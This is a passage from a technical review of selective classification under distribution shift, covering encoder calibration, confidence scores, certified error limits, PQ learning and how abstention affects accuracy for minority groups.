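The satellite encoders were more overconfident under shift than those trained on ordinary photographs, although the two groups were almost identical on clean images. At cloud level 3, the average calibration error was 0.40 for the satellite encoders and 0.24 for the photograph-trained ones. The satellite group had the larger error at every level of every corruption. Errors varied more between individual encoders, from 0.09 for Swin-Tiny, trained on photographs, to 0.59 for the satellite encoder Prithvi.

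Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the embeddings of satellite encoders react too little to corruption. They compared the arrangement of the embeddings before and after corruption, using a similarity measure that is 1 when the arrangement is unchanged. It averaged 0.82 for the satellite encoders and 0.61 for those trained on photographs. If the embedding hardly moves, the linear classifier receives nearly the same input, so its confidence should hardly fall. The satellite encoders also had more test images whose embedding moved more than most and whose prediction was wrong with a confidence above 0.9 (14% of all test images, against 6%).

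Embeddings could change little while accuracy collapsed, probably because the similarity measure mostly reflects the directions in which embeddings vary most, and the information that separates the classes may lie in other directions. Panopticon, a satellite encoder designed for many kinds of sensor, is a clear exception to the explanation, because its embeddings also changed little but it made the fewest confident errors of this kind. The two groups differ in network design, size and training method as well as in their training images, so we cannot isolate the effect of satellite images from this comparison.

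Tests on clean images were almost useless for choosing an encoder that is well calibrated under shift. The encoders' ranking by calibration error on clean images had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with their ranking at cloud level 3. The ranking by accuracy carried over better under cloud, with a correlation of 0.39, but not under sensor noise.

### Three attempts to correct the confidence

Lehmann and colleagues tried three standard ways to improve the probabilities. The first was temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on 400 clean images. At cloud level 3, it slightly raised the calibration error, from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the encoders trained on photographs. This is unsurprising, because the classifiers were already well calibrated on clean images, which left little to correct, and a single temperature fitted to those images cannot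 correct for cloud.

The second, an ensemble of five classifiers, lowered the calibration error at cloud level 3 by about 0.02 on average, from 0.33. The effect varied widely between encoders. At level 5, the ensemble reduced the error by 0.18 for the satellite encoder OLMo-Base but increased it by 0.03 for Prithvi.

This was a weak version of the method, because all five classifiers used the same frozen encoder. If the embedding doesn't capture the cloud, none of the five classifiers can detect it. Training a linear classifier with cross-entropy is also a convex problem, so different starting points lead towards similar solutions, and the classifiers' predictions differ little. The result is weak evidence about ensembles of complete networks, whose members learn different features.

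The third was a Gaussian-process classifier, which is less certain where the many functions that fit the training data differ. It roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud at a similar accuracy, but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. It was also harder to train, and the first version gave unstable results for several encoders.

The researchers judged all three methods by the quality of their probabilities, not by which errors they rejected. The Gaussian process is less confident under cloud, so a fixed threshold should reject more images, but it is unknown whether these would be the ones it misclassifies.

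### Scores trained for rejection under shift

None of these results compares training for rejection with a plain threshold. Jaeger and colleagues built FD-Shifts, a benchmark that allows this comparison. It includes softmax confidence, scores from Monte Carlo dropout, Deep Gamblers, ConfidNet and several methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The shifts range from corrupted images and unfamiliar subclasses to new classes. Softmax confidence performed best overall, as measured by AURC.

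Traub and colleagues, from the same research centre, later evaluated the benchmark with AUGRC. The table shows some of their results before and after a shift, in accepted errors per 1,000 inputs. The values for corrupted images are averages over five levels of corruption.

| Confidence score | Cancer images: same hospitals | New hospital | CIFAR-10: clean | Corrupted | CIFAR-100: clean | Corrupted |
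|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 8.1 | 91 | 4.9 | 68 | 55 | 187 |
| Softmax, averaged over dropout runs | 5.6 | 95 | 4.6 | 60 | 53 | 176 |
| ConfidNet | 4.4 | 86 | 4.7 | 65 | 58 | 192 |
| Deep Gamblers, abstention output | 3.5 | 124 | 4.4 | 64 | 64 | 194 |
| Deep Gamblers, softmax averaged over dropout runs | 3.5 | 149 | 4.8 | 61 | 53 | 175 |

The differences between methods in the table are small compared with the effect of the shift. On CIFAR-10, corruption raised the number of accepted errors about 14-fold for softmax confidence, and the best alternative reduced that number by only about a tenth. Softmax confidence may have been the best method overall in the first evaluation, but it still did not work well under shift.

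The results on cancer images show why it is risky to choose a method by its performance on familiar data. Deep Gamblers let through less than half as many errors as softmax confidence at the original hospitals, but considerably more at the new one. Its abstention output may not have failed, since Deep Gamblers trains a different network, which may have been less accurate on the new hospital's images. The version that ignores the abstention output did even worse there, which suggests that the network was the problem.

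ConfidNet, which learns to estimate confidence for an existing classifier, kept a small advantage at the new hospital. But on wildlife camera photographs it did far worse than softmax confidence both before the shift (82 against 48) and after it (91 against 55), so the shift barely changed the gap. Traub and colleagues found that no score consistently beat softmax confidence, though averaging it over dropout runs helped in most settings.

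The best confidence score can change when the test data include new classes. When Traub and colleagues mixed CIFAR-100 images into the CIFAR-10 test set, the highest unnormalised logit did slightly better than softmax confidence (163 against 166, where lower is better). On the CIFAR-10 test set alone, it did worse (5.6 against 4.9). The test with new classes excluded the network's errors on familiar classes, as Jaeger and colleagues had recommended, so it measured only how well a score detects unfamiliar classes. A score that does well on this test may still miss errors on familiar classes.

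### Reconciling the results

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in how the results were measured. The ResNet-50 that regained its old accuracy on corrupted photographs would have done poorly on the satellite test. At corruption level 2, rejecting 10% of the images could have raised its accuracy from 58.9% to at most 65.4%, and it needed to reject almost half of them to get back to 80.8%. Nobody has reported how accurate the satellite classifiers are when they answer only the quarter of images they are most confident about.

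Their ordering may not differ much either. With softmax confidence, the ResNet-50 accepted 72% of its correct answers and 24% of its errors at level 2. Even if the order within the accepted and rejected groups were random, its error AUROC would be about 0.74. The satellite classifiers had rough estimates of 0.77 at cloud level 3 and 0.70 at level 5, at much lower accuracies. Both sets of results are consistent with an ordering that gets worse but remains useful.

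The severity of the shift explains more of the difference. ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs, and the ResNet-50 lost 11 percentage points of accuracy on them. A cloud that hides the whole scene removes the information needed to classify it, so any correct answers are lucky guesses that no confidence score could rank above the errors. The classifier should abstain on every such image, so the level of its confidence matters there, not the ordering. Real shifts are often milder. Lehmann and colleagues cite *EarthShift*, a 2026 benchmark in which satellite models lost roughly 15 to 20 percent on new regions, sensors and periods.

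Complete networks trained on ImageNet, small networks trained on CIFAR and linear classifiers on frozen encoders may also react differently to shift. Results for the 16 encoders varied under identical clouds, so it is risky to generalise from one of them.

The evidence best supports a qualified version of Cattelan and Silva's view. Under moderate shifts, confidence still separates many errors from correct answers, and lower accuracy may explain most of the measured deterioration. But this holds only when the threshold is chosen with knowledge of the new data. A threshold chosen before the shift often fails because confidence stays too high. The satellite results are strong evidence of that failure, although they overstate how much worse confidence becomes at ranking correct answers above errors.

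A hospital that receives scans from a new machine could restore its old coverage without any labels by moving the threshold until the model again classifies 80% of the scans. If the new scans are harder, this would be the wrong correction, because the model should then classify fewer. The hospital needs correct diagnoses for a sample of the new scans to find out how many the model can safely classify.

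## Can an error limit be guaranteed in advance?

If a hospital collects correct diagnoses for a sample of scans, it can choose a confidence threshold that, with high probability, keeps the error rate among answered scans below a set limit. This guarantee bounds the error rate of one trained classifier, whereas consistency guarantees compare a training method with Chow's rule. It holds even if the network is badly calibrated or its confidence ranks predictions poorly, although with a poor ranking the classifier answers fewer scans. However, future scans must come from the same distribution as the sample.

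### Three hundred answers without an error

Suppose the hospital fixes a threshold and then checks labelled scans that the network has not trained on. The classifier accepts 300 of them and makes no errors. Its true error rate on accepted scans could still be above zero. If that rate were b, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row would be (1 − b)^300. This chance equals 5% when

b = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099,

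and it is smaller for any larger b. The hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that the selective risk is at most about 1%. If the classifier makes k errors, the upper bound is the value of b at which the chance of k or fewer errors is 5%. A single error among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

This calculation works only for a threshold fixed beforehand. The hospital wants the threshold with the highest coverage that meets its limit, so it tries several on the same scans. Each has up to a 5% chance of a bound that is too low, and the hospital is more likely to choose a threshold that happened to produce few errors on those scans. With 13 thresholds, the chance that at least one bound is wrong could be as high as 65%. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among all the thresholds tried, which makes each bound higher.

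| Thresholds tried | Allowed chance of failure for each | Upper bound with no errors among 300 | Error-free answers needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.0% | 299 |
| 13 | 0.38% | 1.8% | 554 |
| 315 | 0.016% | 2.9% | 871 |
| 5,000 | 0.001% | 3.8% | 1,146 |

The number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of thresholds, so a few thousand labels are enough for even a very thorough search.

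### Searching for the threshold

Geifman and El-Yaniv turned this calculation into a procedure for neural networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. It sorts the labelled held-out examples by confidence and first tries the threshold that accepts the more confident half. It then tries a lower threshold if the upper bound on selective risk is below the limit, and a higher one otherwise. Each step halves the remaining range, so 5,000 examples take 13 steps, and the procedure divides the allowed chance of failure equally among them.

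The experiments allowed a total chance of 0.1% that the guarantee would fail. The CIFAR-10 experiment used half of the 10,000 held-out images to choose the threshold and the other half to test it. With a 1% limit, the classifier answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 answered 49% of the images under a 5% limit and 26% under a 2% limit. The error rate on the test images stayed below the limit in every experiment.

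The certificates themselves are less convincing than these results. For the 1% limit on CIFAR-10, the chosen threshold accepted about 3,900 of the images used in the search, with 31 errors. Geifman and El-Yaniv report an upper bound of 0.99%, but their formula gives about 1.5% for these counts, and 1.3% even for a single threshold fixed beforehand. Their best-known result has the same problem. They promise that the true class is missing from the network's top five guesses on at most 2% of accepted ImageNet images, at almost 60% coverage, but the formula gives about 2.3%.

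The proof also has a gap, because it treats the 13 thresholds as fixed when the labels determine every threshold after the first. A safe correction has to cover every threshold the search could have reached, possibly thousands. Alternatively, an engineer can choose a short list of thresholds before looking at any labels.

### What the certificate costs in coverage

*ShiftGuard* takes the second route. It tested five confidence scores on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with 21 thresholds for each score and three sizes of held-out set. It divided a 5% chance of failure equally among the resulting 315 combinations. It chose the thresholds using separate images, so the held-out labels did not affect which thresholds it tested. The table shows the share of test images that the classifier could answer with each score under a certified 5% error limit.

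| Labelled held-out images | Softmax confidence | Feature distance | Softmax, entropy and distance combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 70.8% | none | none |
| 500 | 80.4% | none | 67.7% |
| 1,000 | 84.8% | 62.0% | 80.6% |

Feature distance measures how far an image's internal representation lies from the average for the predicted class. It ranked errors less well than softmax confidence, and the gap grows much larger with few labels. With 250 images, a threshold has to accept at least 171 with no errors to certify a 5% limit. Softmax confidence could meet this requirement because only 8 of the 5,000 test images with the highest confidence were misclassified, compared with 48 of the 5,000 with the smallest feature distance.

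Even for softmax confidence, the guarantee reduced coverage by about 9 percentage points. The certified threshold accepted 845 of 1,000 held-out images and made 15 errors on them, an error rate of 1.8%. The certified upper bound on the error rate was 4.0%, whereas a single threshold fixed beforehand would have had a bound of about 2.7%. On the test images, the error rate was 2.1%, less than half of the 5% limit. A looser threshold answered 93.7% of the test images with an error rate of 4.4%, still within the limit, but 1,000 labels were too few to certify it.

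Despite its name, *ShiftGuard* contains no experiments with shifted data. Its results come from only one training run of one network, so the exact coverages may not carry over to other classifiers.

### Guarantees on average

Anastasios Angelopoulos and co-authors published conformal risk control in 2024. The method guarantees a limit on the loss averaged over held-out samples, rather than a bound that holds for most of them. It requires a loss that can never rise as the threshold gets stricter. Selective risk doesn't meet this requirement, because rejecting correct answers can raise the error rate among the remaining ones. The generalised risk behind AUGRC meets it because it divides the number of accepted errors by the total number of inputs, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

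With n held-out examples, the method takes the lowest threshold for which

(accepted errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit.

With 999 held-out examples and a limit of 5%, the method can choose a threshold that gives up to 49 wrong answers. Averaged over possible held-out samples, a new input then has at most a 5% chance of receiving a wrong answer. Searching over thresholds requires no extra statistical correction, but the guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average, and an unlucky sample can lead to a higher risk. Generalised risk is also measured over all inputs, including those the classifier declines to answer, so if it answers only half of them, a generalised risk of 5% means that 10% of its answers are wrong.

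The method extends conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels for each input. In that field, "coverage" means the share of inputs whose set contains the true label, not the share that receive an answer. A conformal coverage of 90% does not limit selective risk to 10%. Suppose 60 of 100 inputs get a set with only one label, 10 of those labels are wrong, and the other 40 sets all contain the true label. Conformal coverage is then 90%, but a classifier that answers only when the set has one label gets 10 of its 60 answers wrong, or 17%.

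### When the held-out data stop being representative

All these guarantees assume that future inputs resemble the held-out data. The binomial calculation treats accepted held-out examples and accepted future inputs as independent draws from one population. Conformal methods need slightly less, only that the held-out and new examples could have arrived in any order with equal probability. Neither condition holds after a shift. If a fifth of the scans that a hospital accepts come from a new machine, and the classifier gets 30% of those wrong, its selective risk is at least 6%, even if the certified limit was lower.

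Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, measured how far conformal coverage can fall on eight classification tasks from a company's supply chain, such as predicting the payment terms of an order. The classifiers were built from decision trees and trained on data from before February 2020. Lee set the size of the label sets using data from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, aiming for 90% coverage, then tested them on data from after July 2020. The table shows results for five of the tasks, averaged over 50 training runs.

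| Task | Possible labels | Conformal coverage before July 2020 (%) | Conformal coverage afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0 | 81.4 |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5 | 21.8 |
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8 | 13.7 |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6 | 12.4 |

In two of the worst cases, the classifier relied heavily on the order's document number, and only 2% of these numbers appeared in both the training and test data. A careful engineer might have left this feature out, so these results show how badly a guarantee can fail rather than how badly it usually does. In a comparison of periods before the pandemic, the losses were 6 to 143 times smaller.

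In the failing tasks, the label sets became smaller while coverage collapsed. A rule that answers only when the set contains one label would probably have abstained less often when it should have abstained more. Standard tests for distribution shift would not have distinguished the failing tasks, because they detected a shift in all eight, including the one that lost almost no coverage.

Lee also tried an adaptive method that changes the size of the sets as true labels arrive. It raised conformal coverage by 48 to 72 percentage points on the three tasks where coverage had failed worst. But for the sales group, it restored the guarantee by making the sets so large that they conveyed little information, with each containing 74% to 89% of all 459 labels.

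### Answering where all models agree

An older approach can rule out errors entirely, even when the distribution of inputs changes. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) assumes that labels contain no noise and that some model in a known set always gives the correct label. The learner finds every model in the set that fits the training data perfectly, and it labels a new input only if all these models agree. The correct model is one of them, so any label they agree on must be right.

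For example, if the models are cut-off points on a line and the training data contain a negative example at 2 and a positive one at 3, the cut-off could be anywhere in between. The classifier answers "negative" up to 2, answers "positive" from 3 and abstains between them. These answers remain correct however the inputs are distributed, as long as the labelling rule stays the same. At worst, a shift reduces coverage, for instance if most new inputs fall between 2 and 3.

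El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that no other method with certain zero error can answer more inputs. For a finite set of N models and m training examples, the share of inputs from the training distribution that the classifier rejects is at most

(0.69·N + ln(1/δ)) / m

with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 models, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it rejects at most 7%. With 20,000 models the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. They also constructed cases in which the rejected share really is this large, up to a constant factor.

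With infinitely many models, coverage can fall to zero. In one example, the models are straight lines and the two classes lie on arcs that bulge towards each other. However many training points there are, a new point almost always lies between two of them on its arc, slightly closer to the other class than the straight line connecting them. Some line that fits all the training data can therefore misclassify it. Because the classifier abstains when the lines that fit the data give different labels, it rejects almost every new input, although an ordinary linear classifier would label almost all of them correctly.

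Coverage is much better if the inputs come from a fixed number of bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters. For linear classifiers with k features and m training examples, the rejected share then shrinks roughly as (log m)^(k²)/m. This is useful for two or three features. With ten features, the exponent is 100, so the bound is meaningless for any realistic amount of data.

The classifier can check whether all the fitting models agree on a new input without listing them. A linear classifier can add the input to the training data as a positive example and check whether a line still separates the classes, then repeat the check with a negative label. It abstains if a line separates the classes in both cases. El-Yaniv and Wiener also used this test to improve an ordinary confidence threshold, by answering low-confidence inputs on which all fitting models agree.

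Large neural networks can fit almost any labels, so for nearly every new input, some perfectly fitting network would give a different answer. A rule that rejects inputs whenever perfectly fitting models disagree would therefore reject almost everything. If the labels are noisy, there may also be no model in the set that fits the training data perfectly. Wiener and El-Yaniv, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, extended the theory to noisy labels by requiring the classifier to match the best model in the set on the inputs it accepts. The exact method is computationally hard, but an approximation with support vector machines consistently did better than rejecting inputs close to the decision boundary.

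### Learning with arbitrary test inputs

Tolerating a few errors can prevent the collapse in coverage. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues illustrate this in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) with positive examples that form an unknown interval on a line. Suppose all the training examples are negative. The positive interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring training examples, so the zero-error rule has to reject every gap. But if the learner can see 1,000 unlabelled test inputs, it can reject only the gaps that contain more than 20 of them and answer "negative" everywhere else. The interval lies within a single gap, so the learner makes at most 20 errors, or 2% of the test inputs. It rejects fewer than 50 gaps, none of which contains a training example.

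They call the general problem PQ learning, after the training distribution P and the test distribution Q. The two distributions may differ in any way, but the rule that determines the correct labels must stay the same. The learner has labelled examples from P and unlabelled ones from Q, and it has to keep the sum of two terms small:

- the share of new inputs from P that it rejects
- the share of inputs from Q that it accepts and labels wrongly

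The second term is the generalised risk on Q, so the selective risk can be much higher. The first term limits rejections on P because no useful limit on Q is possible in general. If the test inputs don't overlap with the training data, the classifier may have to reject them all. The rejection rate on Q is at most the rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

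The learner needs the unlabelled test inputs because some attacks are noticeable only when many inputs are examined together. A spammer who finds one image that a filter misclassifies can send thousands of near-copies, each of which may look ordinary by itself. The learner therefore has to receive its test inputs in batches or review its answers afterwards.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

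1. Train an ordinary classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Look for another model in the set that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, reject every input on which they differ and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The correct model is always a candidate in step 2, because it agrees with h on the training data. If h misclassified more than a fraction ε of the test inputs and these were still accepted, the search would find a disagreement at least that large and the algorithm would continue. The algorithm can therefore stop only when the error on accepted inputs is at most ε of the test set. It never rejects a training example, so it rarely rejects new inputs from the same distribution. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so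 there are at most 1/ε rounds.

With n labelled training examples and n unlabelled test inputs, and with probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron rejects at most a share ε* of new inputs from P and makes accepted errors on at most 2ε* of those from Q, where

ε* = √(8V·ln(2n)/n) + 8·ln(16/δ)/n.

V is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the models in the set can assign every combination of labels. It is 11 for linear classifiers with ten features. At δ = 0.05, a million examples of each kind give ε* = 0.036, so accepted errors make up at most 7.2% of the test inputs. With 10,000 of each, the limit is 60%, which is too high to be useful. Because of the square root, halving the limit takes about four times as much data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some sets of models need this much data, so no algorithm can avoid it in general. For a neural network whose V exceeds the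 number of examples, the bound gives no guarantee.

Noise weakens the guarantee further. If even the best model in the set errs on a share η of both the training and the test data, no method can guarantee that both terms are below √(η/8). At η = 2%, this limit is 5%.

In one experiment, they trained classifiers to recognise eight handwritten lower-case letters. In one test set, half of the images were the same letters in upper case. SelectiveNet, which sees no test inputs in advance, rejected mostly capitals and misclassified only 0.8% of the images it accepted. In the other test set, half of the images were near-copies of a few misclassified letters, and SelectiveNet's rejection rates imply that it accepted about 73% of these copies. (The reported error rate of 77% is too high for those rejection rates, which allow at most about 48%.) A simplified version of their method trained a second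 model to tell training images from test images, and rejected those that clearly belonged to the test set. It had a low error rate and rejected few ordinary letters on both test sets. An ordinary reject option was therefore enough for the natural shift to capitals, and the unlabelled test inputs helped mainly against the adversarial copies.

### Faster algorithms and rejecting a whole test set

Rejectron needs few rounds, but each one can require a lot of computation. Step 2 amounts to giving the accepted test inputs the opposite of h's labels and finding the model with the fewest errors on this artificial dataset, which is computationally hard even for linear classifiers. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, replaced this step with an easier task called reliable learning, which has to handle noise in only one of the two classes. They also proved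 that PQ learning and reliable learning are equivalent, so no PQ learning method can rely on a fundamentally easier task.

*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave the first complete algorithms that are efficient with many features, for linear classifiers and some other simple models. The training inputs must come from a standard distribution such as a Gaussian, but the test inputs can be arbitrary. Real images don't follow such a distribution, and classifying them requires more complex models. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) is closer to practice and uses Rejectron's idea of searching for disagreement between classifiers to test whether a shift is harmful.

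Another way to make the problem easier is to let the learner reject the whole test set. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), the learner either refuses to give any classifier or returns one that answers every input with an error rate of at most ε. It must return a classifier with high probability when the test and training distributions are the same, so it cannot always refuse. One algorithm trains a classifier and considers all models that differ from it on only a tiny share of the training distribution. It then measures the share of test inputs on which any of these models disagree, and refuses if that share exceeds ε/2, which is 5% when ε = 0.1.

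Accepting or rejecting a whole set of scans suits a hospital that has to decide whether to use a classifier on a new machine at all, but a few unusual scans could cause the whole set to be rejected. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* therefore also includes algorithms that accept a moderate shift. Rejecting a whole set is closely related to rejecting individual inputs, and *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) studies when a learner that does one can be turned into a learner that does the other.

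*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to sequences of decisions. Its example is a self-driving car that has trained only on dry, sunny roads and should pull over in a blizzard. The learner has recordings of an expert's actions in the training environment, but in the new environment it sees only the situations the expert encountered. It follows one policy that fits the recordings and stops as soon as any of a small group of other policies that also fit them would act differently. Applying Rejectron separately at every step would require data that grows with the square of the number of steps. Goel and colleagues remove this dependence when the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the total penalty over a journey stays bounded.

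## Can abstention make errors worse for minority groups?

A limit on selective risk holds only on average across groups. If 5% of a classifier's answers are for one group, and it is wrong on 40% of those and 3% of the rest, its selective risk is still below 5%. In practice, a stricter threshold can raise the error rate of the group that already has the higher error rate, though one might expect it to help both groups.

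Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested ordinary networks on five datasets. Average accuracy rose on all five as coverage fell. Accuracy for the worst group, the one with the lowest accuracy when the network answers everything, rose slowly on one dataset, had no steady trend on three, and fell on the fifth.

### Five datasets with misleading cues

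Each dataset contains a cue that often appears with a label but doesn't determine it. In CheXpert-device, a set of chest X-rays, the network has to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses patients who have the fluid but no tube. These patients matter most because they may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

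Jones and colleagues formed one group for each combination of label and cue, which gives six groups for MultiNLI and four for each of the other datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Smallest group in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | blond hair or not | gender | blond men (1,387 of 162,770) |
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | background | waterbirds on land (56 of 4,795) |
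| CheXpert-device | pleural effusion or not | support device | effusion, no device (5,467 of 112,100) |
| CivilComments | toxic comment or not | mention of Christianity | toxic, with mention (2,446 of 269,038) |
| MultiNLI | whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral to another | negation words | implied, with negation (1,521 of 206,175) |

The smallest group also tended to do worst, except in MultiNLI, where neutral pairs with a negation word did worst. Two of the datasets are partly artificial. Waterbirds has birds pasted onto new backgrounds, and Jones and colleagues selected the X-rays so that the device matched the diagnosis in 90% of the training images. The results therefore show what can happen when a cue is strong, but are weaker evidence of how often it happens in practice.

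"Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups" tested standard image and text networks, fine-tuned to minimise average loss without group information, and applied the same softmax confidence threshold to every group. On CelebA, the more confident the network was about an image from the worst group, the more likely it was to be wrong. On MultiNLI, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second worst. The worst group's error rate was therefore about one and a half times the second worst group's at full coverage, and five times at 50% coverage. Measuring confidence with Monte Carlo dropout instead gave similar results.

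### A two-group example

The counts in this example are invented. A classifier makes predictions for 1,000 patients, 100 of whom belong to a minority. The third column shows what remains after it rejects its 280 least confident predictions. The last column shows Jones and colleagues' group-agnostic reference, which has the same total numbers of correct and incorrect answers but spreads the rejections over the groups at random.

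| Group | Right / wrong, all answered | Right / wrong, confidence threshold | Right / wrong, group-agnostic reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 820 / 80 (91% right) | 630 / 30 (95%) | 615 / 40 (94%) |
| Minority | 60 / 40 (60%) | 30 / 30 (50%) | 45 / 20 (69%) |
| Everyone | 880 / 120 (88%) | 660 / 60 (92%) | 660 / 60 (92%) |

The overall risk–coverage curve shows only an improvement, but the minority's accuracy fell because the threshold removed half of its right answers and only a quarter of its errors. If the same total numbers of right answers and errors had been removed at random, regardless of group, the minority's accuracy would have risen to 69%. In the real experiments, the worst group's accuracy was also substantially lower with softmax confidence than with this random removal, even on MultiNLI, where abstention raised the group's accuracy.

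### What the margin shows

Jones and colleagues explain these results using the margin, which equals the confidence if the prediction is correct and the negative of the confidence if it is wrong. (The margin in the double hinge loss is similar but uses the classifier's raw score.) For two classes, they define confidence as ½·log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the softmax confidence, so it is 0 when p = 1/2. With a threshold τ, the classifier abstains on every prediction whose margin is between −τ and τ, so the remaining correct predictions have margins above τ and the remaining errors have margins below −τ.

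A small increase in the threshold raises a group's accuracy if it removes a larger share of the group's remaining errors than of its remaining correct answers. A group with many very negative margins, which are confident errors, does not meet this condition because the higher threshold removes its correct answers and leaves its errors.

When a group's margins are distributed symmetrically, whether abstention raises or lowers its accuracy often depends only on its accuracy at full coverage. Jones and colleagues prove that if accuracy at full coverage is at least one half, raising the threshold τ never lowers accuracy on the examples the classifier still answers, and if it is below one half, raising τ never increases that accuracy. The proof requires the logarithm of the cumulative distribution to be concave below the mean, which holds for a normal distribution and for an equal mixture of two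 normal distributions with the same variance. For example, if three groups have normally distributed margins with a standard deviation of 1 and full-coverage accuracies of 90%, 60% and 40%, their accuracies at τ = 1 are 98%, 68% and 32%.

The third group resembles the worst group in CelebA, whose accuracy was below 50% from the start. Abstention lowers the second group's error rate, but the ratio of that rate to the first group's rises from 4 to about 17.

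The theorem does not cover every case. In Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, the classifier was correct on more than half of the worst group's examples, but its margins on that group had a longer tail of confident errors. Accuracy on the group first rose and then fell as coverage decreased. Jones and colleagues do not establish which distributions behave like this.

The same paper also derives a condition for doing at least as well as the group-agnostic reference at every threshold. A very low threshold rejects predictions that are about equally likely to be right or wrong, so the share of a group's errors that it catches is proportional to the density of margins near zero divided by the group's error rate. To meet the condition, a group with four times the error rate of another needs at least four times the density near zero. In the bell-curve example, the 60% group has four times the error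 rate of the 90% group but only 2.2 times the density, so it does not meet the condition. If one group's bell curve is just a shifted copy of the other's, the worse group does not beat the reference at any threshold. The margins in CheXpert-device came close to this pattern.

### Training for equal accuracy

This analysis suggests reducing the differences between groups before adding a threshold. Jones and colleagues used group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the highest average loss of any group instead of the average loss over all examples. This made the groups' full-coverage accuracies and margin distributions much more similar. The worst group's accuracy then rose consistently as coverage fell, at about the same rate as the group-agnostic reference, with small gaps on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.

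Accuracy on two MultiNLI groups still fell at low coverage, but by then the network was making predictions on fewer than 1% of their examples. Jones and colleagues inspected 20 of the most confident examples from these groups and found that 17 were mislabeled.

The main drawback of group DRO is that it needs a group label for every training example, though not for new inputs, so someone has to know in advance which cue might mislead the network. The method also does not minimise the average loss, so overall accuracy may be lower.

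### Features that mean the same in every group

In *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2021) prove that abstention improves performance in all groups if the classifier satisfies a criterion called sufficiency. For learned features, this means that a person's group adds no information about the label once the features are known. Their training method uses this criterion to reduce differences between groups in precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) at every coverage level. They tested it on four datasets, including CelebA and CheXpert.

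The criterion suits groups defined by an attribute such as sex, but not the groups that Jones and colleagues used. Those are defined partly by the true label, so knowing an example's group would reveal the label the classifier is meant to predict.

The same problem occurs when a model predicts a number. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) gives an example of predicting medical expenses in which lowering coverage reduced the error for women, the majority, but increased it for men. The paper proves that if the features satisfy the sufficiency criterion, rejecting the inputs with the most variable outcomes never increases any group's average squared error.

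Error rates can still differ between groups even when every group is guaranteed to improve. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) points out that decisions made with a single threshold generally violate sufficiency, even if the scores are perfectly calibrated within each group. The paper's point is about ordinary classification, but a similar problem arises with abstention. Suppose a threshold of 0.9 accepts predictions with an average confidence of 0.98 in one group and 0.92 in another. Even if every confidence is accurate, the error rates on accepted predictions are 2% in the first group and 8% in the second.

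### Separate thresholds and limits

Jones and colleagues did not study whether different groups should get answers equally often. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, let the user set the coverage for each group. They also require demographic parity, which here means that the share of positive predictions among answered cases is the same in every group. The best rule then rejects a band of probabilities around a decision threshold, and both the band and the threshold differ between groups. (The printed formula for the centre of the band lacks a factor of ½.)

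Their method adjusts a trained classifier using unlabelled examples. With two groups and 1,000 examples from each, the coverage of every group is within about 8 percentage points of its target with 95% probability. With 10,000 examples from each, the margin is 2.4 points. Coverage and positive predictions don't depend on the true labels, so these limits hold however poor the classifier is, but they don't limit any group's error rate. In the invented example, a separate threshold could give the minority the same coverage as the majority, but the minority's confident errors would still rank above its correct answers.

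On census data, moderate rejection rates restored the accuracy lost by requiring parity, both overall and within each sex. On German credit data, rejecting 1% was enough, but that is only about two people in a test set of 200. Schreuder and Chzhen warn that their approach assumes whoever handles the rejected cases does so accurately and fairly.

*Fair Classifiers That Abstain Without Harm* (Yin, Ton and colleagues, 2024) requires that no group's error rate exceed its rate under the original classifier, and it caps the abstention rate for each group. An optimiser finds decisions that meet these limits on the training data. A second model is then trained to predict those decisions for new inputs, where the limits may not hold exactly.

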